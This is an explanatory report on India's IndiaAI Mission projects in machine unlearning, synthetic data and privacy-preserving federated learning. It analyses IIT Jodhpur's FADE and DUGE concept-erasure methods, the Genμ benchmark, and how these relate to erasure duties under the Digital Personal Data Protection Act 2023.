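# IndiaAI's funded projects on machine unlearning, synthetic data and privacy

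## The IndiaAI call, the projects it funded and India's data protection law

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's programme for artificial intelligence (AI). A division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it. In October 2024 the Mission chose eight research projects on responsible AI, three of which concern the data that AI models learn from. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur works on machine unlearning, which means removing something a trained model has learned. IIT Roorkee works on using synthetic (artificial) data to reduce bias. IIT Delhi and three partners work on training models without gathering everyone's data in one place. The government chose these projects before most of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) had come into force. The Act gives people a right to demand that organisations erase their personal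 data.

The Union Cabinet approved the Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years (a crore is ten million). MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to Parliament, shows how the government divided this sum among seven areas of work, which it calls pillars. Computing power receives the most, Rs 4,563.36 crore. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which pays for the eight projects, receives the least, Rs 20.46 crore, or about 0.2% of the total. It is also responsible for self-assessment checklists for developers, guidelines and governance frameworks.

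### How the call worked

MeitY's *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI* opened on 22 December 2023 and closed on 4 February 2024, a month before the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. The call belonged to an earlier scheme, the National Program on Artificial Intelligence. By the time the government announced the winners, it was presenting the call as part of the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, NDTV reported.

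MeitY invited proposals on ten themes: machine unlearning, synthetic data generation, algorithm fairness tools, bias mitigation, ethical AI frameworks, privacy-enhancing strategies, explainable AI, ethical certification, governance testing and algorithmic auditing. It planned to fund ten projects for up to two years each. The call was open to universities, research institutes, start-ups at least two years old and companies at least five years old. The criteria included originality, collaboration between different kinds of organisation, a realistic budget and measurable milestones.

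The grant did not provide workstations or servers, so winners had to use their own. They also needed IndiaAI's approval before working with a foreign partner. The lack of hardware matters most for research on large generative models. Unless a team finds computing power elsewhere, the size of its experiments depends on what its laboratory already owns.

IndiaAI received more than 2,000 proposals, according to NDTV, and a committee drawn from several kinds of organisation evaluated them. On 17 October 2024 the state broadcaster reported that eight projects had been selected (News On AIR, *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects*, 2024). IndiaAI's summary of the round does not list algorithm fairness tools or ethical AI frameworks among the winning themes, although one of the eight projects, under the certification theme, is a tool for assessing fairness.

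### The three projects on data

In January 2025, the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, published an annexure giving a title and a one-sentence aim for each project. The table lists the three projects on data, with their aims lightly reworded and IIT Roorkee's long title paraphrased.

| Theme | Partners | Official title | Official aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Machine Unlearning in Generative Foundation Models | Develop a new method for targeted unlearning in open-source generative foundation models, with as little harm as possible to overall performance |
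| Synthetic data generation | IIT Roorkee | In two parts: a way to generate synthetic data that reduces bias in datasets, and a framework for reducing bias across the machine learning pipeline | Develop an algorithm and method for handling bias at the model training and in-processing stage |
| Privacy-enhancing strategy | IIT Delhi, Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Robust Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Models | Develop robust distributed or federated learning algorithms that perform well in an adversarial environment |

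**Machine unlearning** means changing a trained model so that chosen data or knowledge no longer influences it, without retraining from scratch. Each training example slightly shifts a neural network's shared set of numerical weights, so deleting a file from the training set doesn't change the finished model. Retraining on everything except the unwanted data reliably removes its influence. But this costs too much to repeat for every request with a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights and try to preserve the model's other abilities.

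Researchers use "unlearning" for quite different goals. Data erasure removes particular records and their influence from a dataset or model. Concept erasure stops a model from producing a named thing, such as a dog breed or an artist's style, regardless of which records the model learned it from. IIT Jodhpur's methods FADE and DUGE remove concepts from image generators. A person who wants a company to erase her records is asking for data erasure, so the distinction matters for any comparison with the DPDP Act.

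**Synthetic data** are artificial records that resemble real ones. A developer usually fits a program to the patterns in a real dataset, then uses it to generate new records. These can stand in for data too sensitive to share. They can also help address bias by adding examples of a group that the original dataset underrepresents. However, a program fitted to skewed data can reproduce the skew, and one fitted too closely can reproduce real people's records.

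**Federated learning** trains a shared model on data that stay with their holders. A central server sends the current model to, say, twenty hospitals. Each hospital trains it further on its own patients' records and returns only the changes to the weights. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model and starts another round. The changes can still reveal something about the patients' records, and a dishonest participant can send false changes to damage the shared model. A "robust" algorithm keeps working under such attacks.

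The annexure's aims are narrower than the themes in the call, and some have a different focus. MeitY's case for unlearning was about quality. The call describes it as a way to repair models that have learned from "incorrect, irrelevant, or harmful data", including by removing bias and outdated information. It does not give a person's request for erasure as a reason for unlearning. IIT Jodhpur's official aim is consistent with that, since the team is to remove something specific while keeping the model useful, and the aim does not mention personal data.

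The call's synthetic data theme covers datasets that are "limited, biased, or privacy-sensitive", so it includes IIT Roorkee's work on bias. *IndiaAI Launches Research Initiative to Promote Responsible AI Development* (Werner, 2025), a summary of the call, described the theme more narrowly as the creation of "privacy-compliant datasets". The call also warned developers not to introduce false biases through the synthetic records. The Roorkee project's aim covers only bias handling during training, whereas synthetic data normally correct a dataset before training begins. The aim therefore fits the second half of the project's title, the framework for the machine learning pipeline, but leaves out the synthetic data.

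For privacy, the call listed data minimisation, anonymisation, differential privacy (adding carefully measured random noise so that results reveal little about any one person) and privacy-preserving machine learning. The Delhi and Dharwad project addressed the last of these through federated learning. Its official aim concerns performance under attack but doesn't specify whether the attacker wants to extract private information or spoil the model. A defence against one of these attacks may do little against the other.

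The call, the annexure and the answer to Parliament give no grant sizes, start dates or lead investigators for the three projects, but they do allow some rough limits. A project that began at selection and ran for the full two years would have ended in October 2026. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists five more projects, chosen from a second call of December 2024. If the government split the pillar's entire budget evenly among these five and the earlier eight, each would receive about Rs 1.6 crore, with nothing left for guidelines or checklists.

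### What the DPDP Act requires

The official documents on the first round (the call, the annexure and the answer to Parliament) do not link the projects to the DPDP Act. The link comes from commentators. Werner wrote that by 2025 the programme "linked directly" with the Act and that funded teams had to demonstrate compliance with data protection rules. Werner also wrote in the same article that officials chose ten projects in August 2024 and that the Cabinet approved the Mission in July 2024. Official records contradict both statements, so the claim about the Act is weak evidence. Even if the claim were right, requiring researchers to handle data lawfully is different from commissioning them to build tools that help others obey the law.

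The Act and the projects do partly overlap. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Government of India, 2023) defines personal data as data about an individual who is "identifiable by or in relation to such data". It calls that individual the Data Principal. The Data Fiduciary is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and a Data Processor handles data on the Fiduciary's behalf. Processing covers automated operations from collection and storage to use, sharing and erasure. On an ordinary reading, training a model on customers' digital records would count as using them.

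Section 6 lets a Data Principal withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be about as easy as consenting was. The Data Fiduciary must then stop processing her data within a reasonable time and make its Data Processors stop too, unless the law requires or authorises the processing without her consent. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. A company that trained a model on her data before she withdrew consent could therefore argue that the training was lawful and is already complete.

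The Act makes erasure both a duty and a right. Section 8(7) requires a Data Fiduciary to erase personal data when the person withdraws consent, or as soon as it is reasonable to assume that the data no longer serve their purpose, whichever comes first. The person does not have to request this, and the only exception is when the law requires the Data Fiduciary to keep the data. Section 12 lets a person request erasure of data that she consented to share or voluntarily provided. The Data Fiduciary may refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it still needs them for the purpose it originally stated. Neither section mentions models trained on personal data, so it is unclear whether a company must alter such a model and whether unlearning would satisfy the Act.

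Under rule 8(3) of the implementing rules, MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), a Data Fiduciary must keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year after the processing, for purposes listed in a schedule, and then erase them. The rules give the example of an e-book shop that must keep a customer's order details for a year even if she deletes her account. Indian law will therefore often deliberately delay erasure, even of the original records, which are far easier to delete than their influence on a model.

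Federated learning relates more closely to the duty of security. Section 8(5) requires "reasonable security safeguards" against data breaches. Rule 6 sets the minimum, which includes encryption or masking, access controls, logs that reveal unauthorised access, and backups. Federated learning is not on that list. It could reduce the harm from a breach because there would be no central store of raw records to copy, but each participant would still have to protect the data it holds.

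Several exclusions limit the Act's reach. Section 3 excludes personal data that the Data Principal made public herself, or that someone else made public under a legal obligation. The Act's example is a blogger who posts her own details on social media. This exclusion matters for generative models because developers train many of them on material from the open web. It covers a photograph that a woman posts of herself, but not one that a stranger posts without her involvement.

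Section 17 exempts processing necessary for research, archiving or statistics, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular Data Principal and the work meets government standards. University projects such as these three could well qualify. A bank that later used their methods on its customers' data to decide on loans could not rely on the exemption for those decisions. Section 17 also exempts the State and its agencies from the erasure duties in sections 8(7) and 12(3), so those provisions would not require a ministry that trained a model on citizens' records to erase even the records. The government can also exempt companies it chooses, including start-ups, from section 8(7).

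### When the law takes effect

Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but most of it is not yet in force. MeitY issued the rules in November 2025, after a consultation that drew 6,915 responses, according to the Press Information Bureau, and the government scheduled the Act to take effect in stages. The definitions and the provisions setting up the regulator, the Data Protection Board of India, took effect on 13 November 2025. Registration of consent managers, companies that let people give and withdraw consent for many services in one place, followed on 13 November 2026. The sections on consent, erasure, security and exemptions take effect on 13 May 2027.

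Chambers' *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 MeitY proposed bringing the compliance deadline forward to 13 November 2026 for Significant Data Fiduciaries, organisations the government designates for the volume or sensitivity of their data. MeitY also wanted the one-year retention rule in force within 90 days of the change. The ministry's statement of 14 November 2026, carried in IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), still gives 13 May 2027 for people's rights, organisations' obligations and the Board's penalty process. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that a separate order in 2026 clarified data audit duties and consent for children and people with disabilities.

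The Board also lacks a chairperson and members. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, but a ministry official told reporters that the appointments were still not final on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Companies can apply to the Board for registration as consent managers, but the ministry's announcement named no Board members, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026). The Board's power to hear complaints about erasure begins only in May 2027, so it cannot rule on trained models before then.

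### Delivery of the eight projects

In June 2025 Kavita Bhatia, the Mission's chief operating officer, said the first results, four tools, would appear between September and December that year on AIKosh, the government's online platform for AI resources, according to Elets eGov's *India to roll out four responsible AI solutions on AIKosh this September* (2025). She was speaking in an interview on the sidelines of a consultation in Delhi, according to *How IndiaAI’s New AI Solutions Will Make Tech More Trustworthy*, a blog post by the software vendor Watsoo.

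The coverage does not make clear which four projects Bhatia meant. TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Gets Real* lists their areas as machine learning, bias mitigation, risk analysis and fairness assessment, and Elets eGov has nearly the same list. "Machine learning" was not one of the eight themes. It may be a mistake for "machine unlearning", which would put IIT Jodhpur among the four, but "machine learning" also appears in the titles of the Roorkee and Delhi projects.

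Nishpaksh, a fairness tool from one of the eight projects, has since appeared on AIKosh. Its logo's file name has a timestamp from late January 2026, which suggests that the tool arrived shortly after the period Bhatia had given. The platform also offers a data privacy module that finds sensitive information in text, images and video and redacts or encrypts it. The module's description mentions neither unlearning nor federated learning. In March 2026 the government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), still described all eight projects as "underway".

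## How IIT Jodhpur removes concepts from image generators

IIT Jodhpur's team has published two methods for targeted unlearning in models that generate images from text prompts. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) introduced FADE (Fine-grained Attenuation for Diffusion Erasure), which removes one concept while protecting similar ones. *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (Thakral, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) introduced DUGE (Decremental Unlearning without Generalization Erosion), which removes several concepts one after another.

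Both papers acknowledge support from the IndiaAI Mission, so they count as outputs of the project, but some of the work probably predates the grant. The papers came out in March 2025, five months after the government chose the project, and DUGE's reference list shows that the team consulted several web pages in November 2023, a month before the call for proposals opened.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

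Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to captioned pictures and teaching a neural network to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network uses the prompt to predict the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts part of it. After perhaps 50 steps, a clear picture remains. Stable Diffusion, the open model the Jodhpur team used, works on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

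The prompt acts through cross-attention layers, which calculate how strongly each word should influence each part of the picture. Removing a concept means changing the weights so that its name no longer leads to the usual noise predictions. This is difficult because similar concepts rely on the same weights. As Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a cross-attention layer multiplies a numerical representation of each word by matrices of weights. Words with similar representations produce similar results, so a change that suppresses one word also affects similar words. When they removed the art style "Abstractionism" from a model, the styles with the most similar representations deteriorated most.

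### How FADE protects similar concepts

FADE first finds the adjacent concepts, which are similar to the target (the concept being removed) but which the model should still be able to draw. The model generates pictures of every concept on a list, such as a list of dog breeds. CLIP, an existing image encoder, turns each picture into a series of numbers, and FADE averages these for each concept. It then keeps the five concepts whose averages are closest to the target's. For the Welsh Springer Spaniel, these are the Brittany Spaniel, English Springer, English Setter, Cocker Spaniel and Sussex Spaniel.

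Thakral and colleagues support this step with a theorem. It shows that, if the features are independent within each class, classifying images by their nearest neighbours approaches the accuracy of an ideal classifier as the number of examples grows. But the theorem is about recognising images and doesn't show that the nearest concepts are the ones unlearning will damage, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

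FADE next trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each large weight matrix it modifies, it trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape, and adds that product to the original. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while two thin matrices of 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000 have only 8,000 in total, so training takes little compute. Because the original weights are unchanged, anyone who can remove the add-on can recover the original model.

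Training adjusts the add-on to reduce a total loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour:

$$L_{\text{FADE}} = \lambda_{\text{er}} L_{\text{er}} + \lambda_{\text{adj}} L_{\text{adj}} + \lambda_{\text{guid}} L_{\text{guid}}$$

Each λ is a weight that the researchers choose. The three losses work as follows:

- The erasing loss, $L_{\text{er}}$, pushes the noise prediction for the target away from the original model's prediction for it and towards the predictions for adjacent concepts. It falls to zero once the gap reaches a set margin.
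- The adjacency loss, $L_{\text{adj}}$, penalises any change in the predictions for adjacent concepts.
- The guidance loss, $L_{\text{guid}}$, pulls the target's prediction towards that of a neutral "null" concept, so that nobody has to pick a replacement for each target.

The base values of λ are 3 for erasing, 1,000 for adjacency and 50 for guidance, and they may vary with the target. Training takes 500 rounds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. This modest requirement matters because the IndiaAI grant did not provide servers.

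### How well FADE works

A method can score perfectly on erasure by wrecking the model. Thakral and colleagues therefore combine two measures. Erasing accuracy is the share of pictures made from the target's name that a classifier does not recognise as the target. Adjacency accuracy is the share of pictures of adjacent concepts that it labels correctly. The Erasing-Retention Balance (ERB) score is their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either number is low:

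$$\text{ERB} = \frac{2 \times \text{erasing accuracy} \times \text{adjacency accuracy}}{\text{erasing accuracy} + \text{adjacency accuracy}}$$

The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. For the Welsh Springer Spaniel, FADE scores 99.60 on erasing and 92.60 on adjacency. Twice their product is 18,445.92, and dividing that by their sum, 192.20, gives 95.97. Another method, Receler, erases the breed completely but keeps only 2.40% of its neighbours, so it scores 4.68. An ordinary average would have given Receler 51.2.

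The table compares FADE with Receler and three other methods: Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Semi-Permeable Membrane (SPM) and Concept Ablation (CA). The classifier's results cover only the Welsh Springer Spaniel. The human results cover nine targets, three each of dogs, flowers and birds.

| Method | Classifier: erased / kept (%) | Classifier: ERB | People: erased / kept (%) | People: ERB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
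| FADE | 99.60 / 92.60 | 95.97 | 51.94 / 69.62 | 59.49 |
| CA | 63.00 / 66.67 | 64.75 | 30.13 / 53.05 | 38.43 |
| SPM | 57.80 / 65.12 | 61.24 | 40.83 / 61.66 | 49.13 |
| ESD | 100.00 / 20.00 | 33.34 | 73.33 / 37.22 | 49.38 |
| Receler | 100.00 / 2.40 | 4.68 | 86.66 / 0.03 | 0.06 |

FADE does very little damage by the classifier's measure. Average accuracy on the five adjacent breeds falls roughly three points from about 95.5% before unlearning. Nearly all of the loss comes from the closest breed, the Brittany Spaniel, which drops from 95.42% to 81.85%. Across all nine targets, FADE's ERB score is between 94.60 and 98.62, at least 15 points above the best rival each time. Adjacency accuracy also stays above 75% when the test covers the 100 nearest concepts, 95 of which FADE did not protect during training.

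Scores were much lower when people judged the pictures. Forty participants each judged 81 pictures after seeing real examples of each concept. FADE still came first, but its ERB score was 59.49, and participants judged the target successfully erased in barely half the cases. Part of the gap may be human error, since few people can tell a Welsh Springer Spaniel from an English one. The published results include no human scores for the original model, which would have shown how large that error is.

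Human error is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same participants judged Receler's erasure successful 86.66% of the time. FADE's erasing loss moves the target towards its neighbours, so a prompt for a Welsh Springer may well produce another spaniel. A classifier trained to separate breeds would count that as a success, but a person might not notice the difference. The classifier also learned the breeds from Stable Diffusion's images, so it may not recognise a breed that the altered model draws slightly differently. The human result is more relevant to someone who wants a recognisable thing removed.

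Thakral and colleagues also tried to recover the removed concepts with Ring-A-Bell, a program that searches for prompts that get around unlearning. After unlearning with FADE, the classifier still recognised the target in 20.8% of the resulting dog pictures, compared with 92.8% for the original model. The figure fell from 45.8% to 5.4% for birds and from 65.4% to 1.3% for flowers.

### What each loss contributes

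To see what each loss does, the team trained FADE on the Welsh Springer Spaniel with some of the losses missing.

| Losses in use | Erasing accuracy | Adjacency accuracy | ERB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.60 | 92.60 | 95.97 |
| Erasing and guidance | 25.40 | 80.24 | 38.58 |
| Adjacency and guidance | 28.00 | 95.08 | 43.26 |
| Erasing and adjacency | 100.00 | 76.12 | 86.44 |
| Erasing only | 43.60 | 90.44 | 58.83 |
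| Guidance only | 31.80 | 78.16 | 45.20 |

Without the adjacency loss, the score falls to 38.58, almost entirely because erasing accuracy drops from 99.60 to 25.40. Adjacency accuracy falls only from 92.60 to 80.24, and had erasing accuracy stayed at 99.60, the score would still have been about 88.9. Thakral and colleagues read the lower score as proof that the adjacency loss protects the neighbours, but they do not explain why a loss meant to protect neighbours should be necessary for erasing the target.

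Compared with the "erasing only" row, adding the adjacency loss raises erasing accuracy from 43.60 to 100 and lowers adjacency accuracy from 90.44 to 76.12, even though this loss is meant to protect neighbouring concepts. It does protect them when combined with guidance alone. The λ values may suit only the full combination, or the losses may interact in some other way, and an ablation on one breed isn't enough to tell. The full method works well on the classifier's measure, but the reason is less clear than the paper suggests.

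### Removing concepts one after another

Requests to remove concepts from a model would arrive over time. Repeated unlearning can gradually ruin the model's ability to generate images of any kind, a problem that Thakral and colleagues call generalization erosion. DUGE tries to prevent it with three loss functions.

Its unlearning loss acts on attention maps, which record how strongly the prompt influences each part of the picture. DUGE compares the original model's map for the target concept with its map for an empty prompt. The difference shows where the concept has its effect. DUGE then subtracts that difference from the empty-prompt map and trains the model to match the result:

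$$A_{\text{goal}} = A_{\text{empty}} - (A_{\text{concept}} - A_{\text{empty}})$$

Suppose one patch of the picture has a value of 0.4 for an empty prompt and 0.5 for "apple". The goal for that patch becomes 0.3, so the word "apple" now steers the model away from the places where an apple would have appeared.

The other two losses protect the rest of the model. DUGE keeps a small memory of unrelated captions and pictures that the original model made from them, and trains the model on these. It also penalises weights that move far from the values they had after the previous removal. Training focuses on unlearning at first and shifts towards the memory later. With 50 items in the memory, removing a concept took 25 minutes on one A100. Retraining Stable Diffusion 2, the model in these tests, would take roughly 150,000 hours of processor time, according to Lee and colleagues.

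The team tested DUGE on four sets of five everyday objects. In Set 1, it removed apples, broccoli, backpacks, traffic lights and umbrellas, in that order. After the first four removals, a classifier still recognised umbrellas in 85.63% of pictures, down from 98.85% at the start. After the fifth, it recognised each of the five objects in no more than 11% of pictures.

To measure damage to pictures of other things, the researchers generated pictures with the original and altered models from about 4,800 captions that named none of the five objects. They compared the two sets using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the sets have more similar visual features. They used naive fine-tuning as a baseline, which retrains the model to draw a random substitute, such as a banana for "apple".

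| FID on Set 1 after each removal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUGE | 2.44 | 2.55 | 3.31 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 7.01 | 13.01 | 11.19 | 24.24 | 14.12 |
| DUGE without the memory | 3.77 | 8.14 | 66.16 | 248.52 | 351.43 |
| Unlearning loss only | 3.84 | 8.36 | 76.22 | 250.75 | 347.02 |

The memory clearly contributes the most. Without it, the model can no longer draw any of the five objects after four removals, including the umbrellas it was still supposed to keep. The limit on weight change makes almost no difference by itself. Even the full method allows a little erosion with each removal, so the paper's description of DUGE as apparently "entirely resistant" to erosion is too strong. That description came from comparing DUGE with two published methods, ESD and Forget-Me-Not, on pictures from just two prompts, for a violin and an airplane. Naive fine-tuning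 is also an easy baseline to beat, because it deliberately teaches the model wrong associations.

DUGE has more difficulty with similar objects. In another test, it removed basketballs, then golf balls, then tennis balls. Thakral and colleagues report accuracies of 14.39% for golf balls and 65.5% for tennis balls, apparently after the golf ball step, when the model should still have been able to draw tennis balls. They give no starting figure for tennis balls, so the size of the loss is unclear. DUGE's memory holds general images and does not single out concepts similar to the target, which FADE was designed to protect.

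Fifteen people also judged 25 pictures from Set 1 and gave DUGE an average of 95.6% for removing the objects. This is far above FADE's 51.94% for erasure, but the comparison is uneven because an apple is much easier to recognise than a breed of spaniel. The participants did not rate how well DUGE preserved other concepts.

### How later researchers rate DUGE

*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2025) tested DUGE under harder conditions. The team, from IIT Hyderabad and Sony AI, removed ten concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, including Brad Pitt, Lionel Messi, Mickey Mouse and Van Gogh's style. They used an AI model that can interpret images to judge the results, which they averaged over five different removal orders. The paper also introduced a new method, LACU, and tested Lee and colleagues' gradient projection, which removes the part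 of each weight update that would disturb similar concepts.

| After ten removals | Targets erased | Related concepts kept | General concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACU | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Gradient projection | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DUGE | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| ESD (cross-attention version) | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

DUGE avoids the collapse seen in ESD and most of the other methods in the comparison, but about a quarter of its pictures still showed something it should have removed. Even after five removals, its erasure score was only 0.69, much worse than in the Jodhpur team's own five-step tests, which used household objects and one simple prompt, "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. Famous people, cartoon characters and art styles in more varied scenes are probably harder to remove. Putting DUGE's erasure and related-concept figures into the ERB formula gives about 67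 out of 100, compared with 80 for LACU and 70 for gradient projection.

Like FADE, LACU assumes that the nearest concepts need the most protection. It finds them by looking for prompts that lead the diffusion model to make similar noise predictions, whereas FADE compares finished pictures. It also replaces each prompt with a close alternative, so that "a sliced apple" on a cutting board becomes "a sliced red fruit" in the same scene. The process takes about an hour per concept on three newer processors, so LACU's better results require considerably more computation. George and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, as the Jodhpur team did when testing FADE, but left FADE out of their comparison.

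Lee and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of continual unlearning in these models and do not cite DUGE, which appeared eight months earlier. Their results help explain DUGE's slow decline. They found that successive removals push a model's weights further and further from their original values, even when the total amount of training is the same as for removing everything at once. DUGE keeps the weights close to their values after the previous removal, so small changes can still add up.

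### What the team has not yet tested

FADE's tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DUGE's use Stable Diffusion 2, both released in 2022. Lee and colleagues found that repeated removals with ESD also ruined the larger SDXL, so newer models don't necessarily avoid the problem. They don't establish how the problem develops in transformer-based image generators. Thakral and colleagues acknowledge that DUGE works only in models with cross-attention and that a carefully designed prompt might still bring back traces of a removed concept.

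Both methods start from a concept's name and train on pictures the model generates. They don't need the original training data, which helps developers working with someone else's open model, but they don't remove a particular person's records. The group continued its work on image generators with *Genm* (Thakral, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing unlearning methods. The project's official aim covers generative foundation models in general, which would include language models, but FADE and DUGE have only been shown to work on image generators.

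## Testing unlearning, and whether it meets the legal duty to erase

*A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning studies differ so much in their aims and measurements that it is hard to compare methods fairly. The IIT Jodhpur group responded to this problem with Genμ, a shared benchmark that it also turned into a competition. Genμ tests whether a model has stopped drawing a concept, but an erasure request under the DPDP Act concerns a person's data. A method could therefore do very well on Genμ without satisfying such a request.

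### The Genμ challenge

The group and its partners ran the competition alongside a workshop at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in Hawaii on 19 October 2025. In *2nd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing*, Thakral, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2025) justified the event by the cost of retraining large generative models whenever something in them needs to change. On the Genμ Challenge's *About the Challenge* page, the organisers thank IndiaAI for its support, so the competition counts as an output of the project.

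Participants started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same model as in FADE's tests, and chose one of three tasks:

- In single-concept unlearning, they made a separate model for each target and submitted 20 models.
- In multi-concept unlearning, they removed several targets from one model at the same time.
- In continual unlearning, they removed targets from one model in sequence, as if requests were arriving over time.

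The data are a spreadsheet of prompts and concepts in three sets. The forget set lists the targets, the adjacency set lists similar concepts, and the locality set lists unrelated ones. A target could be an object, an identity or a style (Vatsa, 2025, *Join us for the Genμ Challenge on Generative Machine Unlearning*). The organisers released no images, for ethical and legal reasons.

The Genμ paper by Thakral and colleagues includes baseline results for widely used unlearning algorithms. The challenge website names Concept Ablation, ESD and FADE as examples of the state of the art. FADE is the organisers' own method, so they were setting a test in which it was a leading contender. They built it to protect adjacent concepts, which is one of the test's criteria.

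The criterion is still reasonable. *EMMA*, a 2026 benchmark, also covers visually similar concepts and indirect descriptions. It tested five erasure methods on objects, celebrities, art styles, sexual content and copyrighted material, and found that they performed poorly when a prompt implied the target without naming it.

The competition's organisers set a deadline of 1 August 2025 and planned a paper on the results. They offered the three best teams co-authorship if they beat the baseline, according to Genμ Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Technical faults on Kaggle, which hosted the public leaderboard, then led them to consider only models that teams sent in directly. In April 2026 the organisers were still promising on their website to announce the winners "soon", so outsiders had no official ranking to show whether any entrant had beaten the baselines.

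### How the score works

Genμ's Erasing-Retention-Robustness (ERR) score is the harmonic mean of five accuracies:

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{5}{\frac{1}{A_{\text{fgt}}} + \frac{1}{A_{\text{ret}}} + \frac{1}{A_{\text{adj}}} + \frac{1}{A_{\text{ind}}} + \frac{1}{A_{\text{adv}}}}$$

$A_{\text{fgt}}$ measures how well the model has stopped producing the target, $A_{\text{ret}}$ how well it still produces unrelated concepts, and $A_{\text{adj}}$ how well it still produces adjacent ones. The other two measure robustness, $A_{\text{ind}}$ to prompts that approach the target indirectly and $A_{\text{adv}}$ to prompts that an attacker designs to bring it back. FADE's ERB score combined only erasing and adjacency accuracy. The organisers initially planned a "Forgetting-Retention Score", with robustness as an additional test, according to the U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge @ U&Me 2025 Workshop* (2025).

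Suppose a model scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20, the last for adversarial prompts. The ordinary average is 0.74, but the ERR score is 0.52, which is five divided by the sum of the reciprocals (about 9.59). Doubling the weakest figure to 0.40 would raise the ERR score to 0.71, whereas raising the best from 0.95 to 1.00 would barely change it. A model that has erased nothing or kept nothing scores close to zero.

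The organisers break ties by how far the weights have moved from the original, ranking smaller changes higher. This suits someone who wants to repair a model with as little disruption as possible. It would count against retraining from scratch, which usually produces very different weights but is the surest way to remove a particular record's influence.

### One photograph and three kinds of erasure

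Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself to an app, consents to the company training an image generator on it, and withdraws her consent after training. Once the Act's erasure provisions are in force, the company will have to erase her personal data when any compulsory retention period ends. It could delete the file, remove the file's influence on the model, or stop the model from producing her likeness, and each of these requires different work and a different test.

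| Aim | Evidence of success | FADE and DUGE | Genμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored photograph | No copy remains with the company or its Data Processors | Do not address this | Does not measure this |
| Remove the photograph's influence on the model | Nobody can tell the model from one trained without the photograph | Do not address this | Does not measure this |
| Stop the model producing her likeness | Neither direct nor indirect prompts produce her | May help if the model connects her name with her face | Can measure this for a named identity |

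The Act clearly covers the stored file. Neither Jodhpur method removes the photograph's influence on the model. FADE leaves the original weights unchanged beneath a removable add-on, so they still contain whatever the photograph contributed. DUGE changes the weights, but its training goal comes from the model's response to a concept's name, and it isn't designed to reproduce a model trained without her photograph.

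Even preventing the model from generating her likeness could be difficult. Stable Diffusion connects Brad Pitt's name with his face, so George and colleagues could include him as a target when they compared the Jodhpur group's DUGE with their own method, LACU. The model may not connect a private person's name with a face, which would leave FADE and DUGE without a useful starting point. It might still have memorised her photograph and reproduce it from a prompt that doesn't mention her.

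### Why removal and suppression are different

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in detail against treating removal and suppression as interchangeable. Removal eliminates the effect of particular training data, while suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely. Most unlearning methods for generative models use suppression, which does not guarantee that the original data no longer affect the model.

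Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, such as those taken at Disney World, but no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character. It still produced a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for one. Similarly, a company could retrain its model without the woman's photograph, and the model could still draw her because it had learned her face from friends' pictures.

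A company would also have to decide which pictures to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person appears only in the background. Section 12 of the DPDP Act covers data that a person consented to share or voluntarily provided, so a request may not cover a picture that a friend uploaded. Whichever pictures it covers, finding them all in a huge dataset would require image-recognition tools, which are imperfect.

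When the woman withdraws consent, removal seems closer to what she is asking for. Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy if the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent. Suppression can even conflict with deletion, since a filter that blocks pictures of her may need to keep information about what she looks like.

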